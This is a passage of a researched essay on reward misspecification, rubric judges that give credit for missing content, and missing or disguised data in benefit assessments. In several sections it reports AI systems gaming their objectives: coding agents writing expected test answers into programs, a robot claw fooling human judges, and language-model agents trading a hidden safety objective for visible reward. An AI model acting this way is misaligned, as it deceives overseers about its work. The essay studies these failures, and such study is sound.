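*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the effect of an omission more directly. Its researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Adding a recommendation for a risky and unnecessary test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, less than the change of about one point from rewording an answer. No criterion forbade such a test, so this error had in effect zero weight. However, the paper attributes much of the overall decline in quality to adding up criteria, which lets an answer make up for failing a crucial one by meeting easy ones.

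### Credit for content that is missing

A rubric can also contain the right criterion and still reward the wrong answer. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient with a stent who asks how often to go for check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says that guidelines differ between regions but doesn't ask the question or give a schedule, and the judge still marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this *vacuous credit*, a high score on a criterion when the answer contains none of the information or action that the criterion requires.

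To measure how often this happens, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a strong model, GPT-5.5, remove everything that satisfied the criterion. As a control, they removed only generic statements and kept the required content. Two judges then graded the edited answers.

| Judge | Kept the credit after losing the required content | Kept the credit after losing generic statements |
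| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

When GPT-4o-mini graded answers, deleting the content that a criterion required reduced the share that kept their credit by only 11 percentage points more than deleting filler did. GPT-5.4-mini detected the deletion more often but still gave credit for the missing content in more than two thirds of cases.

These errors can reverse what a model learns. A common training method, GRPO, generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose three answers score 0.5 each and a fourth scores 0.6, of which 0.2 is vacuous credit. The average is 0.525, so training reinforces the fourth answer. Without the vacuous credit, the fourth answer would have scored 0.4 against an average of 0.475, and training would have discouraged it.

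Vacuous credit is closer to a wrong data entry than to a missing field, since the rubric includes the requirement but the judge wrongly marks it as met. It therefore calls for a different remedy, a more accurate judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the stronger judge. Replacing it with the stronger judge also reduced the fall in overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 points to 0.95. Some of the remaining fall may come from faults that no criterion mentions, for which even a better judge cannot deduct points.

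The stent example falls between the two, as the amputee's foot entry did. Fan and Yoon point out that a remark about regional differences arguably meets a criterion that requires only that the answer "considers the patient's location". By accepting that remark, the judge would be applying the rubric as written, and someone would have to rewrite the criterion to require the model to ask.

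## How much of reward misspecification missing features explain

The delivery robot, the hospital tool and the medical rubrics all had objectives that left something out. *Reward misspecification* is a specification failure in the objective that engineers train a learning system to maximise. The argument that missing features are its main cause has four premises:

1. An objective scores outcomes only through the features it represents.
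2. It is therefore indifferent to everything else.
3. Where the two compete, optimisation sacrifices what the objective leaves out.
4. Most known reward failures have this form.

The first three premises describe a mechanism, and each holds under certain conditions. The fourth is about how often that mechanism causes failures, so testing it requires a count of real failures.

### When the mechanism works

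Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because two outcomes with the same value on every feature in the objective get the same score. But an objective can represent features that nobody named. For example, developers often train a network to predict which answers people prefer, and that network may reward politeness even though no one specified it.

Premise 2 fails if the omitted thing affects something the objective includes. If the delivery company also deducted points for complaints, complaints about broken parcels would lower the robot's score even without a term for breakage.

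Premise 3 needs the most conditions. The system's actions must affect the omitted thing, protecting it must lower the score, and the optimisation must be strong enough to find this trade-off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes optimisation carried to its limit, but developers often restrain it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to train a language model on human preferences, in which the model loses points for drifting from its original behaviour. This penalty helps protect good qualities of the original model that the reward ignores.

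The mechanism appears in current systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier language models on small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. The models earned high rewards but did worse on the hidden objective, and training them on the visible reward did not close the gap. These results support premises 2 and 3 but have no bearing on premise 4, because safety was deliberately left out of the reward.

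### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, a patient with diabetes and the video game Riverraid. They trained systems on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one. They sorted the faults into three classes:

- *Misweighting*: the reward has the right features but the wrong relative importance.
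- *Wrong ontology*: the reward uses a different feature to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of travel time.
- *Wrong scope*: the reward measures the right thing over too small an area or period.

Five of the nine lowered the true reward, according to their summary.

| What the designers want | Fault in the reward | Class | Is a feature missing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short journeys, little acceleration | Penalty for changing lanes is too small | Misweighting | No |
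| Short journeys, little acceleration | Average speed replaces journey time | Ontology | No, a different measure replaces it |
| Short journeys, little acceleration | Counts speed only near a junction | Scope | Arguably, speed elsewhere |
| Balance of health, economy and politics | Ignores political cost | Ontology | Yes |
| Low cost to a diabetic patient | Health risk replaces cost | Ontology | Arguably, the price of insulin |

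Only one of the five cases is a plain omission, or three on a generous count. In the epidemic case, larger models imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their policy would have been unpopular because the public could see few signs of infection, but the reward had no term for unpopularity.

The traffic example with average speed is different because the reward covered every car but measured the wrong thing about them. Larger models learned to stop a car on the slip road so that it never joined the highway. This left its passengers stuck but raised the average speed, because the stopped car counted as only one slow vehicle and the many cars on the main road no longer had to brake for it.

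Whether the diabetes case is a failure depends on the patient. Larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. A richer patient might prefer that treatment.

The count of five is also slightly uncertain. The summary lists a misweighted Riverraid reward as harmless, but when Pan and colleagues trained a system on it for longer, the true reward eventually fell. Another Riverraid reward added a feature, a penalty for shooting, and did no harm as models grew. The larger models shot less, survived longer and scored more points.

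The researchers constructed these nine cases to cover several kinds of fault, so they can't be used to estimate how common omissions are. They do show that a reward can cause harm without omitting anything.

### What published rewards get wrong

Research on self-driving cars provides a less artificial set of examples. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers, including every one they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. In at least 13, the reward function included habits that usually make for good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of only results. This adds an extra feature to the reward. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

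Knox and colleagues could work out for nine of the rewards whether a car would score higher by staying parked or by driving halfway to its destination and crashing. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score. The points for progress probably outweighed the penalty for a collision, which is misweighting. Even the strictest of the nine would have scored driving above staying parked for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk American teenager.

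The review treats missing features as a separate fault, with passenger comfort as the example, but it does not count how many rewards had this fault. The number could be high. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving objective should probably cover, and common official measures such as miles per collision cover two of them.

Published failures may also underrepresent missing features. A reader can find a bad weight by doing arithmetic on the reward, but has to think of a missing feature on their own. The best-known list of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, accepts only behaviours that are "clearly hacks", not merely poor solutions, so it would exclude a car that gives its passengers a slightly rougher ride.

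Surveys of language models don't provide a count either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) divides reward hacking, in which a system scores well in an unintended way, into four mechanisms. One is neglecting qualities that nobody measures, which fits premise 4. The other three are exploiting errors in a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, and tampering with the environment where the tests run. Nobody has shown which of the four is most common, so "most" in premise 4 is a guess.

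### Harm with every feature present

A wrong weight can do nearly as much damage as an omission. Take the earlier example in which two attributes share 10 units, so a + b = 10, and the true value is √a + √b. Suppose the designers include both attributes but give a ten times the weight of b. The system then maximises

$$10\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$$

At the maximum, moving a tiny amount from b to a gains nothing, so 10/(2√a) = 1/(2√b). This gives a = 100b, or about 9.9 units for a and 0.1 for b. The true value is 3.46, compared with 4.47 for an even split and 3.16 if the designers leave b out. The wrong weight therefore causes 77% as much loss as leaving b out.

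The table gives the result for other weights. In the last column, logarithms replace the square roots in both the true value and the proxy.

| Weight of a relative to b | True value with square roots | True value with logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 2 to 1 | 4.24 | 3.10 |
| 10 to 1 | 3.46 | 2.11 |
| 100 to 1 | 3.19 | −0.02 |
| b left out | 3.16 | No finite value |

A mild error in the weights causes little loss, which may be why most of Pan and colleagues' misweighted rewards did no harm as models grew. With square roots, a severe error causes almost the same loss as an omission. With logarithms, omission is much worse, because any positive weight on b keeps b above zero and the loss finite. Omission is therefore more dangerous than misweighting when running out of something would be a disaster.

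A reward can also give too much credit to a step on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* has an example with three states: waiting, a chore and a goal. Waiting is worth 0 and the chore −1. If the goal is worth 100 and each visit requires 100 steps of waiting and one of the chore, a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 a step.

Suppose the designers' reward covers all three states and gives the goal its correct value, but also gives 5 points for the chore because it leads to the goal. Repeating the chore forever then earns 5 points a step, while the full cycle earns about 1.03, so the system never reaches the goal. Its true score is −1 a step, the worst possible.

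A reward learned from people's choices can contain the same error. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, and a system that observes this choice may infer that they prefer the taste of vegetables.

### When the designer is mistaken

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a fault that starts with the designer's beliefs. They count a reward as misspecified if the best behaviour under it can violate the designer's expectations. In their example, a machine can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor mistakes each for the other.

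If she rewards the switch she believes is safe, the machine ends up in the unsafe state. Rewarding the other switch would work, but she would reject that reward because she thinks the switch leads to the unsafe state. No reward she would endorse gives her what she wants, so the remedy is to correct her belief.

This conclusion holds only if she rewards the switch presses themselves. If she could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there, so the example is partly about a missing feature, the outcome. But designers often reward actions because outcomes are rare or hard to measure, as in the driving papers, and a false belief about what an action does can then lead them to misspecify the reward.

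The two researchers also simulated designers with slightly wrong maps of a grid world. A simplified form of inverse reward design, the method meant to protect robots from lava, violated an average of 0.9 to 6 of the designer's expectations, depending on the map.

### When the system misreads a choice

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied systems that learn a reward from people's choices. Suppose a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

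The robot uses a standard formula for the chance that a person with tastes θ picks option c from a set C:

$$P(c\mid\theta,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

Here r_θ(c) is how much such a person values the option, and β is how reliably people choose what they value. Suppose the shopper either likes flashy packs, and values the flashy one at 1 and the plain one at 0, or wants a bargain, and values the flashy one at 0 and the plain one at 1. The robot considers both equally likely at first, and β is 2.

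If C contains both packs, a shopper who likes flashy packs would buy the flashy one 88% of the time, and a bargain hunter would buy it 12% of the time. After the purchase, the robot is 88% sure that she likes flashy packs. If C contains only the flashy pack, both kinds of shopper would certainly buy it, so the robot stays at its initial 50%.

In randomised simulations, the typical mistake about the choice set C did not make the robot's behaviour worse, and some mistakes improved it by luck. But Freedman and colleagues also found cases in which the person's choice was, by their true goals, the worst of the options the robot thought they had. The robot then learned roughly the opposite of what the person wanted.

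### When the reward is right

A system can learn a wrong goal even from a correct reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat this as a separate problem in *Goal Misgeneralization*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game agent that earns a reward only when it collects a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level. When someone moves the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

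The reward contains the right feature, but in the training levels the coin was always at the end of the level. This is not strictly reward misspecification, so it does not count against premise 4, but it does mean that a complete reward would not prevent every failure of this general kind. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the two problems can produce similar failures, which makes the cause hard to identify.

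*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, shows how easily poor optimisation can be confused with a misspecified reward. Students change the reward for falling into a pit in a small simulated world. At +20, falling in is the best strategy under the reward, and the agent learned to do it in all ten runs. At +5, avoiding the pit would score higher, but a poorly optimised agent still fell in, which the exercise's creators at first mistook for reward hacking.

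### Can any failure count as a missing feature?

A defender of premise 4 could reply that every misspecified reward, properly described, lacks a feature. For example, the reward with weights of 10 to 1 lacks an extra term for b, and the supervisor's reward lacks the feature "which switch is really safe".

Wang and colleagues come close to this position with their *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*. They argue that a reward reduces many features to a simple score, so a valid proof and an invented one, for example, may score the same. Under strong optimisation, the model then learns the easier way to earn that score, and the model and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve the blind spot. They apply the hypothesis to behaviours ranging from long-winded answers to tampering with tests.

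But compression cannot be the whole problem, because the true objective in their formulation also reduces many features to one number. The reward with weights of 10 to 1 uses the same two features as the true value and still ranks outcomes wrongly. If "missing feature" covers this case too, premise 4 becomes true by definition and no longer helps a designer decide what to fix.

Watching a system's behaviour will not settle how much of its reward misspecification comes from missing features. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that several different rewards usually fit the same behaviour. After a failure, a critic can therefore often find some extra feature that would account for it.

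A test with two parts would give the claim content:

- *Naming.* Someone who knows the task but has not seen the failure can name the feature, and it is specific enough to measure. "What the designers really want" does not qualify.
- *Adding.* Giving that feature its correct weight, with the rest of the objective unchanged, removes the failure.

If adjusting an existing feature fixes a misspecified reward as well as adding a missing one would, omission is not the better explanation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, some of which include the repair. The table applies this test to four of them and to two earlier examples.

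| Failure | Repair | Missing feature? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epidemic policy ignores political cost | Add political cost | Yes |
| Boat in a racing game circles a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points | Reward finishing the race (untested) | Probably |
| StarCraft units let an enemy's shield recover so that they can damage it again | Pay only once for the same shield points (one option) | Probably not |
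| Pokémon player watches moving flowers and water because new screens earn points | Require a bigger difference between screens | No |
| Robot claw hovers in front of an object so that human judges think it has gripped it | Add visual cues that help the judges see depth | Missing from the judges' view |
| Game agent runs past the coin | Vary the coin's position in training | No |

The boat's developers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, so they could easily have named finishing as a feature. Even in this case, the failure also depended on the game's design. Dharna and colleagues point out that the boat would probably not have gone in circles without the lagoon, where the targets kept reappearing.

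The hospital tool also does fairly well on the test, since illness was easy to name and including it in the label removed most of the disparity. Nobody has yet checked whether adding the missing information to the medical rubrics would reduce their failures.

*EvilGenie* (2025) suggests that coding agents may cheat more often when a problem's requirements are unstated. Three agents sometimes wrote the expected test answers into their programs instead of solving the problem. Each did this on two to four of the nine problems with ambiguous instructions, but on at most three of the 145 clear ones. This is weak evidence because only nine problems were ambiguous, and they may differ from the clear ones in other ways. A better experiment would clarify the instructions for those nine and run the agents again.

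The test undercounts omissions. A case fails the naming part if nobody who knew the task could have thought of the missing feature, as with lava in a world of grass and dirt, even though it may be the purest kind of omission. The test is therefore most useful for omissions that a careful designer could have prevented.

### A blank in a record and a gap in an objective

The gait code and the delivery robot's reward share a mathematical structure. Let φ(x) be the information about a situation x that a record or an objective keeps. If φ(x) = φ(y), any rule that uses only φ must treat x and y the same way. This applies both to a form that records 0 for both wheelchair users and steady walkers and to a reward that scores whole and broken parcels the same.

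A nurse can fill a blank in a record by checking a fact about one case, but filling a gap in an objective requires knowing what the designers value. The robot could have an exact count of the parcels it had broken and still go on throwing them. Rubin's classes of missing data don't apply to objectives either, because they describe how the probability that a value is missing depends on the data, and an objective has no set of partly observed values.

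The harm also differs, because a robot that doesn't account for breakage breaks more parcels, while a benefits rule that omits disability doesn't make anyone more disabled.

One kind of gap can still cause the other when developers learn an objective from data. The people judging the robot claw saw it from a single angle and could not perceive depth, so the reward learned from their judgements did not depend on a real grip. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studied a related effect in simulation. The simulated preferences depended on accurate features, but the learning system saw distorted versions of them. Larger distortions tended to make the learned reward less accurate, while more comparisons improved it.

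But missing information in the data does not always produce a missing feature in the objective. The record of the peanut purchase does not show whether the shopper rejected the cheaper pack or never saw it, so this is an unrepresented absence, as in the gait code. The reward the robot learns from this record still includes price, quantity and packaging, and only their weights are wrong.

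## Methods for finding unrepresented absences

The purchase record doesn't show whether the shopper who bought the expensive peanuts had noticed the cheaper pack, although she could tell the robot. Most searches for unrepresented absences have the same limit. An analyst who has only the existing data can find some disguised blanks and rule out some explanations for visible ones, but learning what nobody recorded requires new information.

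### Little's test and tests of missingness graphs

The best-known test for missing data, which Roderick Little published in 1988, checks whether blanks are missing completely at random (MCAR). It needs a table with visible blanks and works as follows:

1. Sort the records into groups according to which columns are blank.
2. In each group, calculate the average of every column that has values.
3. Compare these averages with the ones to expect if the blanks had nothing to do with the data.
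4. Combine the differences into one number and calculate how often chance alone would produce a number that large. If the answer is less than 5%, the data are probably not MCAR.

*The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which uses the test on students' grades, gives a formula for the number of available comparisons. The formula adds up the number of filled columns in each group and subtracts the number of columns in the table. If the result is zero, the test cannot be run.

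In the earlier example of 1,000 benefit claimants, if the table has only the impairment column, one group has an answer and the other has none, so the formula gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Adding the application route gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. The analyst can then see that 32% of people with an answer applied on paper, compared with 100% of people with a blank, so the blanks are not MCAR. But if the software had stored every blank as "no", all 1,000 people would be in one group with both columns filled, and the formula would give 2 − 2 = 0. Little's test cannot detect this hidden missingness because there are no blanks to group people by.

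Even when blanks are visible, a failed test does not show whether the data are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR), according to *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data. The test also assumes normally distributed data, so it can be unreliable for categorical data such as the application route.

Passing a test for data missing completely at random (MCAR) can also be uninformative. In simulations with 100 records, *Testing MCAR via covariances* (2025) found that Little's test became much worse at detecting departures from MCAR as the number of columns grew. A standard software version of Little's test accepts at most 30 columns, while the Arkansas care assessment had more than 280 questions. The newer test in *A Novel Test of Missing Completely at Random* (2023) worked better on data that were not normally distributed, but it needs at least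 one column with no missing values.

An analyst who has drawn a missingness graph can test some of its assumptions separately. Suppose a survey records everyone's age but lacks some answers on income and impairment. The graph assumes that, among people of the same age, income has no effect on whether they answer the impairment question. To check this, the analyst takes people of the same age who gave their income and compares the incomes of those who answered the impairment question with the incomes of those who did not. If they differ, the graph is wrong, and Mohan and Pearl suggest adding a link between income and the missingness indicator for impairment. Nabi and Bhattacharya designed tests for three broad classes of graph in *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022). These classes cover surveys and long studies that some people leave early.

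Mohan and Pearl prove that no such test can check whether a person's impairment affects whether their impairment field is blank. The analyst would have to compare impairment among people who answered with impairment among people who did not, which is unknown. If the analyst fills the gaps by assuming that the two groups are alike, the completed data will agree with the assumption whether or not it is true. This untestable claim is often the one that matters most to a benefits agency.

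### Detectors of disguised missing values

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *disguised missing value* for a valid-looking entry that stands for a missing one. In its example, a company database requires a tax number for every employee, and somebody types 12 345 678 901 for a new employee who has not supplied one. Ronald Pearson drew attention to the problem in 2006, and several programs now search for such values.

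The simplest approach is to look for values that don't fit the rest of the column. The program in *ptype* (2019) recognised −99 as a code for missing data in a column of whole numbers. FAHES, a detector from 2018, also looks for common values whose records resemble a random sample of the whole table. For example, if an online form preselects "Albania" as the visitor's country and people from everywhere forget to change it, the visitors listed under Albania will look like visitors in general.

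Newer tools use language models, which can recognise a placeholder from its meaning. *Cocoon* (2024) describes a tool that identified a default date this way. In another example, every US social security number in a column began with 999. A statistical check found nothing wrong because all the numbers followed the same pattern, but the language model could supply examples of what genuine numbers look like. Neither example shows how often such tools catch these errors.

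Any of these programs should find the weight of 0.1 kilograms that assessors enter on the Canadian home-care form when someone refuses to be weighed. They would be unlikely to find absences recorded as 0 in the gait field, where 0 is also a valid and common answer. Bhadauria and colleagues write that detection can become impossible when a disguised value appears only a few times and fits the rest of the column. Detection is no easier when the value is common but most of its uses are genuine.

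*Data Smells in Public Datasets* (2022) describes columns that contain only "yes" and blanks, where the blanks may mean "no". A program can flag such a column, but only someone who knows how people filled it in can tell what the blanks mean.

### Estimating how many cases are hidden

An analyst who can't tell which "no" entries are wrong may still be able to estimate how many are. Learning from positive and unlabelled data is designed for this, but the result depends heavily on what share of cases the analyst assumes the record captures. In the claimants' table with the blanks erased, a share of 60% implies 80 hidden cases, 50% implies 120 and 70% implies about 51.

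The method can also help an agency decide whom to contact first, because a model of who tends to have a "yes" may rank the "no" entries by how doubtful they are.

### Why no analysis of a table finds a missing column

Suppose two towns use the same benefit form, which has no question about hearing loss. Nobody in one town has hearing loss, while a fifth of the people in the other do. If hearing loss is unrelated to everything on the form, the two towns' tables of answers could be identical, and any program that reads only the table must then give the same result for both.

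If hearing loss has no column of its own but affects another, such as missed telephone appointments, an analyst may notice that one town has more missed appointments than the other columns can explain. Night shifts or bad phone lines could produce the same pattern, so somebody who knows the town has to identify the cause, just as doctors had to explain why asthma seemed to protect people with pneumonia.

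Bhadauria and colleagues treat missing columns as faults in the schema and exclude them from their catalogue of 35 types of error. They add that detecting even missing rows usually requires comparison with an outside source. A language model might suggest a question about hearing because similar forms include one. That would be useful, but the suggestion would be based on those other forms rather than on the table.

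### Comparing the record with a second source

A second source can reveal missing facts about individuals, as payroll records did in the UK Child Benefit checks. It can also show that a schema lacks a field. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs marks some disabilities as permanent, but insurance claims have no field for this.

When no list of individuals is available, a total may be enough to measure the gap. Ford and colleagues list a study of 351 general practices in Greater Manchester with 253,477 patients over 65. It compared the practices' dementia registers with the number of cases expected from national estimates, and found that the registers held 45.4% of that number. A similar comparison across 7,711 practices in England gave 41.6%. These studies show that many patients are missing from the registers, but not which ones. The percentages also depend on the estimates, so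 if Greater Manchester had less dementia than the national figures implied, its registers were more complete than they seemed.

Comparing two sources can fail to reveal a group that is missing from both. Suppose 200 people have a condition, but only 100 of them ever see a doctor. Two medical lists each include 80 of those 100, chosen independently, so 64 people are on both. A standard way to estimate the total is to multiply the sizes of the lists and divide by the overlap, which gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. The lists appear consistent, but the estimate leaves out the 100 people who never see a doctor.

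### Checking a random sample of "no" records

An agency can also draw "no" records at random and find out whether each one is right. If it checks 300 and finds no errors, it can limit how high the true error rate is likely to be. With an error rate of p, the chance of 300 correct records in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

The agency can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of its "no" records are wrong. When a check finds no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records checked. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

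If errors are common, the agency will want to estimate their rate instead. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is largest when the rate p is one half, so 400 checks are enough to estimate any rate to within about 5 percentage points. If one "no" in eleven is wrong, as in the claimants' erased table, the margin is 2.8 points.

If the condition is rare, an error rate within the 1% limit can still leave out a large share of cases. Suppose an agency has 1,000 "yes" records and 100,000 "no" records. If 1% of the "no" records are wrong, the agency is missing 1,000 people, or half of all cases. The 300 clean checks would not rule this out.

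A sample can also miss a serious problem in a small group. If 5% of the records come from one region, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if all 15 are correct, the error rate in that region could be as high as 18%. An agency that has reason to worry about a group should draw a separate sample from it.

This method requires far fewer contacts for the same precision when the blanks are visible. Suppose the claimants' agency can afford to contact 60 people, and all of them answer. If it kept its 240 blanks, it can draw all 60 from them and expect about 20 to be impaired. Its estimate for all claimants would be 20%, with a range of about 17.5% to 22.5%, far narrower than the 12% to 36% it could justify without contacting anyone. If the software had erased the blanks, the agency would have to draw from 880 people and would expect to find only five or six who are impaired. The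 range would then be roughly 14% to 26%.

The result also depends on where the checker looks. Rereading the file may turn up an ulcer that nobody copied into the foot field, but it won't reveal one that nobody examined. Ford and colleagues explain that medical researchers usually have to send questionnaires to the patient's doctor, which is expensive. Mohan and Pearl suggest tracking down a random sample of the people who did not respond to a survey, and cite a study of patients in four provinces of Zambia who had dropped out of HIV treatment. A checker who asks only the questions on the form will not find a need that the form leaves out.

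### Running constructed cases through the system

Testers can invent a person, decide what the outcome should be, fill in the form according to the manual and see what the system does. For example, they might describe someone who walks steadily and someone who uses a wheelchair, who get the same gait code in Missouri. If the system refuses both of them help to prevent falls, the testers know that something is wrong because they know what the code leaves out.

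Testers who start by inventing a person and then fill in the form may find that it has no field for an important fact about that person. If they start with the form and choose a value for each field, they can only create people the form can describe. Constructed cases that start with a person are therefore well suited to finding missing fields and answers that should have been "does not apply". They cannot show how often a nurse fails to ask a question, because the testers already know everything about the invented person.

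Working through a case by hand may expose a fault, as it did in Arkansas with the wrong calculation in Ethel Jacobs's case. Fan and Yoon tested rubric judges on cases they constructed by deleting the content that a criterion required.

The method's weakness is the choice of cases. The Arkansas algorithm used about 60 questions, and even if each had only two possible answers, there would be more than a billion billion combinations. Testers have to choose a few, and they are likely to overlook the same situations the designers did. Disabled people and their aides would probably suggest better cases.

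### Asking the people affected

People who depend on a decision often know facts that the form omits. Around 100 people came to Legal Aid of Arkansas in one year about their hours of care. Most had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost 20% to 60% of those hours. Legal Aid concluded that the cuts seemed to fall hardest on the people with the most severe limitations.

The reports to Legal Aid were a valuable warning, but they could not show how common the problem was. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, about 4,000 of the programme's 8,000 people faced cuts, so Legal Aid heard from a small share of them. People with large cuts had the most reason to seek help, which may explain part of the pattern. To estimate a rate, a state would have to ask a random sample of people open questions, such as what help they need that the assessor did not ask about.

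### What appeals can and cannot show

An appeal also lets people supply missing facts, and some officials treat the number of appeals as a measure of how well a system works. In July 2026, shortly before Nebraska began removing people from Medicaid under its work requirement, the state's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, told the health-policy podcast Tradeoffs that appeals were "the ultimate bellwether" of whether a state had got its process right. Nebraska had no appeals at that point because nobody had yet lost coverage.

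The interviewer, Dan Gorenstein, objected that some people with a strong case would never appeal, so the state would not see them. Gonshorowski replied that the state hoped to reach people before that point through publicity and contact from staff. This outreach may prevent some mistakes, but it doesn't let the state count the rest. Gonshorowski also said that staff review each denial several times. If they use the same file each time, they can catch a clerk's error but can't discover a fact missing from the file.

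The number of appeals depends on how many decisions are wrong and how many people challenge them. Suppose 1,000 people lose coverage. There will be 10 justified appeals if 50 of the decisions are wrong and 20% of the people wrongly denied coverage appeal, but also if 500 are wrong and 2% appeal. Nebraska has reason to worry about the second possibility. Tradeoffs mentions a survey in which 55% of Medicaid recipients were completely unaware of the new requirements. When its producer tried the state's helpline, she had to call several times, waited about 30 minutes and was disconnected once.

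A low success rate for appeals also doesn't necessarily mean that most decisions were right. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer, says that at one point before the federal ruling, 196 people in Arkansas had appealed and only nine (4.6%) had won. But the diabetes omission alone adversely affected about 19% of beneficiaries, or about 37 of the 196 if the people who appealed were typical. Brant Fries of interRAI argued that this omission was not an error, but even if he is right, nobody could have appealed over the cerebral palsy bug before it was discovered. Most of the nine winners were Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds, so even the successful appeals are little help in judging whether the assessments were accurate.

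Some hearings bring out new facts. Arkansas Online describes an appeal by Mr King, who testified that he was far less able to move around or get out of his chair than a year earlier. He won, and De Liban called for the state to use the assessment more consistently. But the form already had questions about movement. A hearing is less likely to help someone whose need has no field on the form, unless the person in charge can consider more than whether staff followed the rule.

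People also need to know what to challenge. Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that a federal judge barred Arkansas from cutting Jacobs's care until it sent her a notice that adequately explained why. Better notices make appeals fairer and more informative.

Many successful appeals are therefore good evidence of a problem, but having few is only weak evidence that there is none. Nebraska could measure wrong decisions much better by contacting a random sample of the people who lost coverage and did not appeal. With 400 replies, it could estimate the share of wrong decisions to within 5 percentage points.

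### Finding gaps in an objective

Designers of learning systems can look for similar gaps in an objective. One sign is human behaviour that the system's features cannot explain. For example, a robot carrying coffee across a desk might have only two features, its distance from a laptop and its height above the table. If a woman pushes its arm away from herself without changing either, no weights on those features would explain why she would want to push it. Either she bumped the arm by accident or she cares about something the robot has no feature for.

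*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes earlier work by Andreea Bobu and others that uses this idea. The robot measures how well its features explain a person's demonstrations or corrections and flags any it cannot explain. This can reveal that a feature is missing without anyone having listed it, though it doesn't identify the feature. The method can fail if the missing feature varies with a known one. If the push had moved the cup away from both the woman and the laptop, the robot could have attributed the push to the laptop. People also cannot correct behaviour they never see, so on a training ground without lava, the method would not have revealed that the penalty for lava was missing.

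Merker and colleagues' own method deals with features that the robot has but that people did not teach well. It begins with a list of candidate features and a set of demonstrations, and sorts the features into three groups:

- *Well taught.* The demonstrations handle the feature consistently, so the robot keeps what it learned from them.
- *Underspecified.* The feature matters, but the person paid too little attention to it while teaching. The robot discards what it learned and treats every weight as equally plausible.
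- *Irrelevant.* A language model judges that the feature has nothing to do with the task, and the robot sets its weight close to zero.

The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better. It is now most uncertain about the underspecified features, so it chooses pairs that differ in them. It can also tell the person which feature to pay attention to.

The researchers simulated two tasks in which a robot arm carried an object, and left one or two important features underspecified. On average, their method scored 13.0% higher than standard question selection after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up. When the method wrongly classified a well-taught feature as underspecified, the robot started with a worse estimate and needed extra answers to recover.

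In a study with 12 people, better-targeted questions and explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of underspecified features in every condition, so the study did not test the robot's ability to find the gaps. In simulations where only one feature was underspecified, explanations eventually lowered the robot's score, because people who attended to that feature alone taught the robot nothing about how to balance it against the others.

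The method's main limit is that it assumes the candidate list includes every important feature. Each simulated task had four relevant features and four distractors. The robot will never ask about a feature missing from the list, which resembles a form field that doesn't exist, whereas an underspecified feature resembles a field that nobody asked about.

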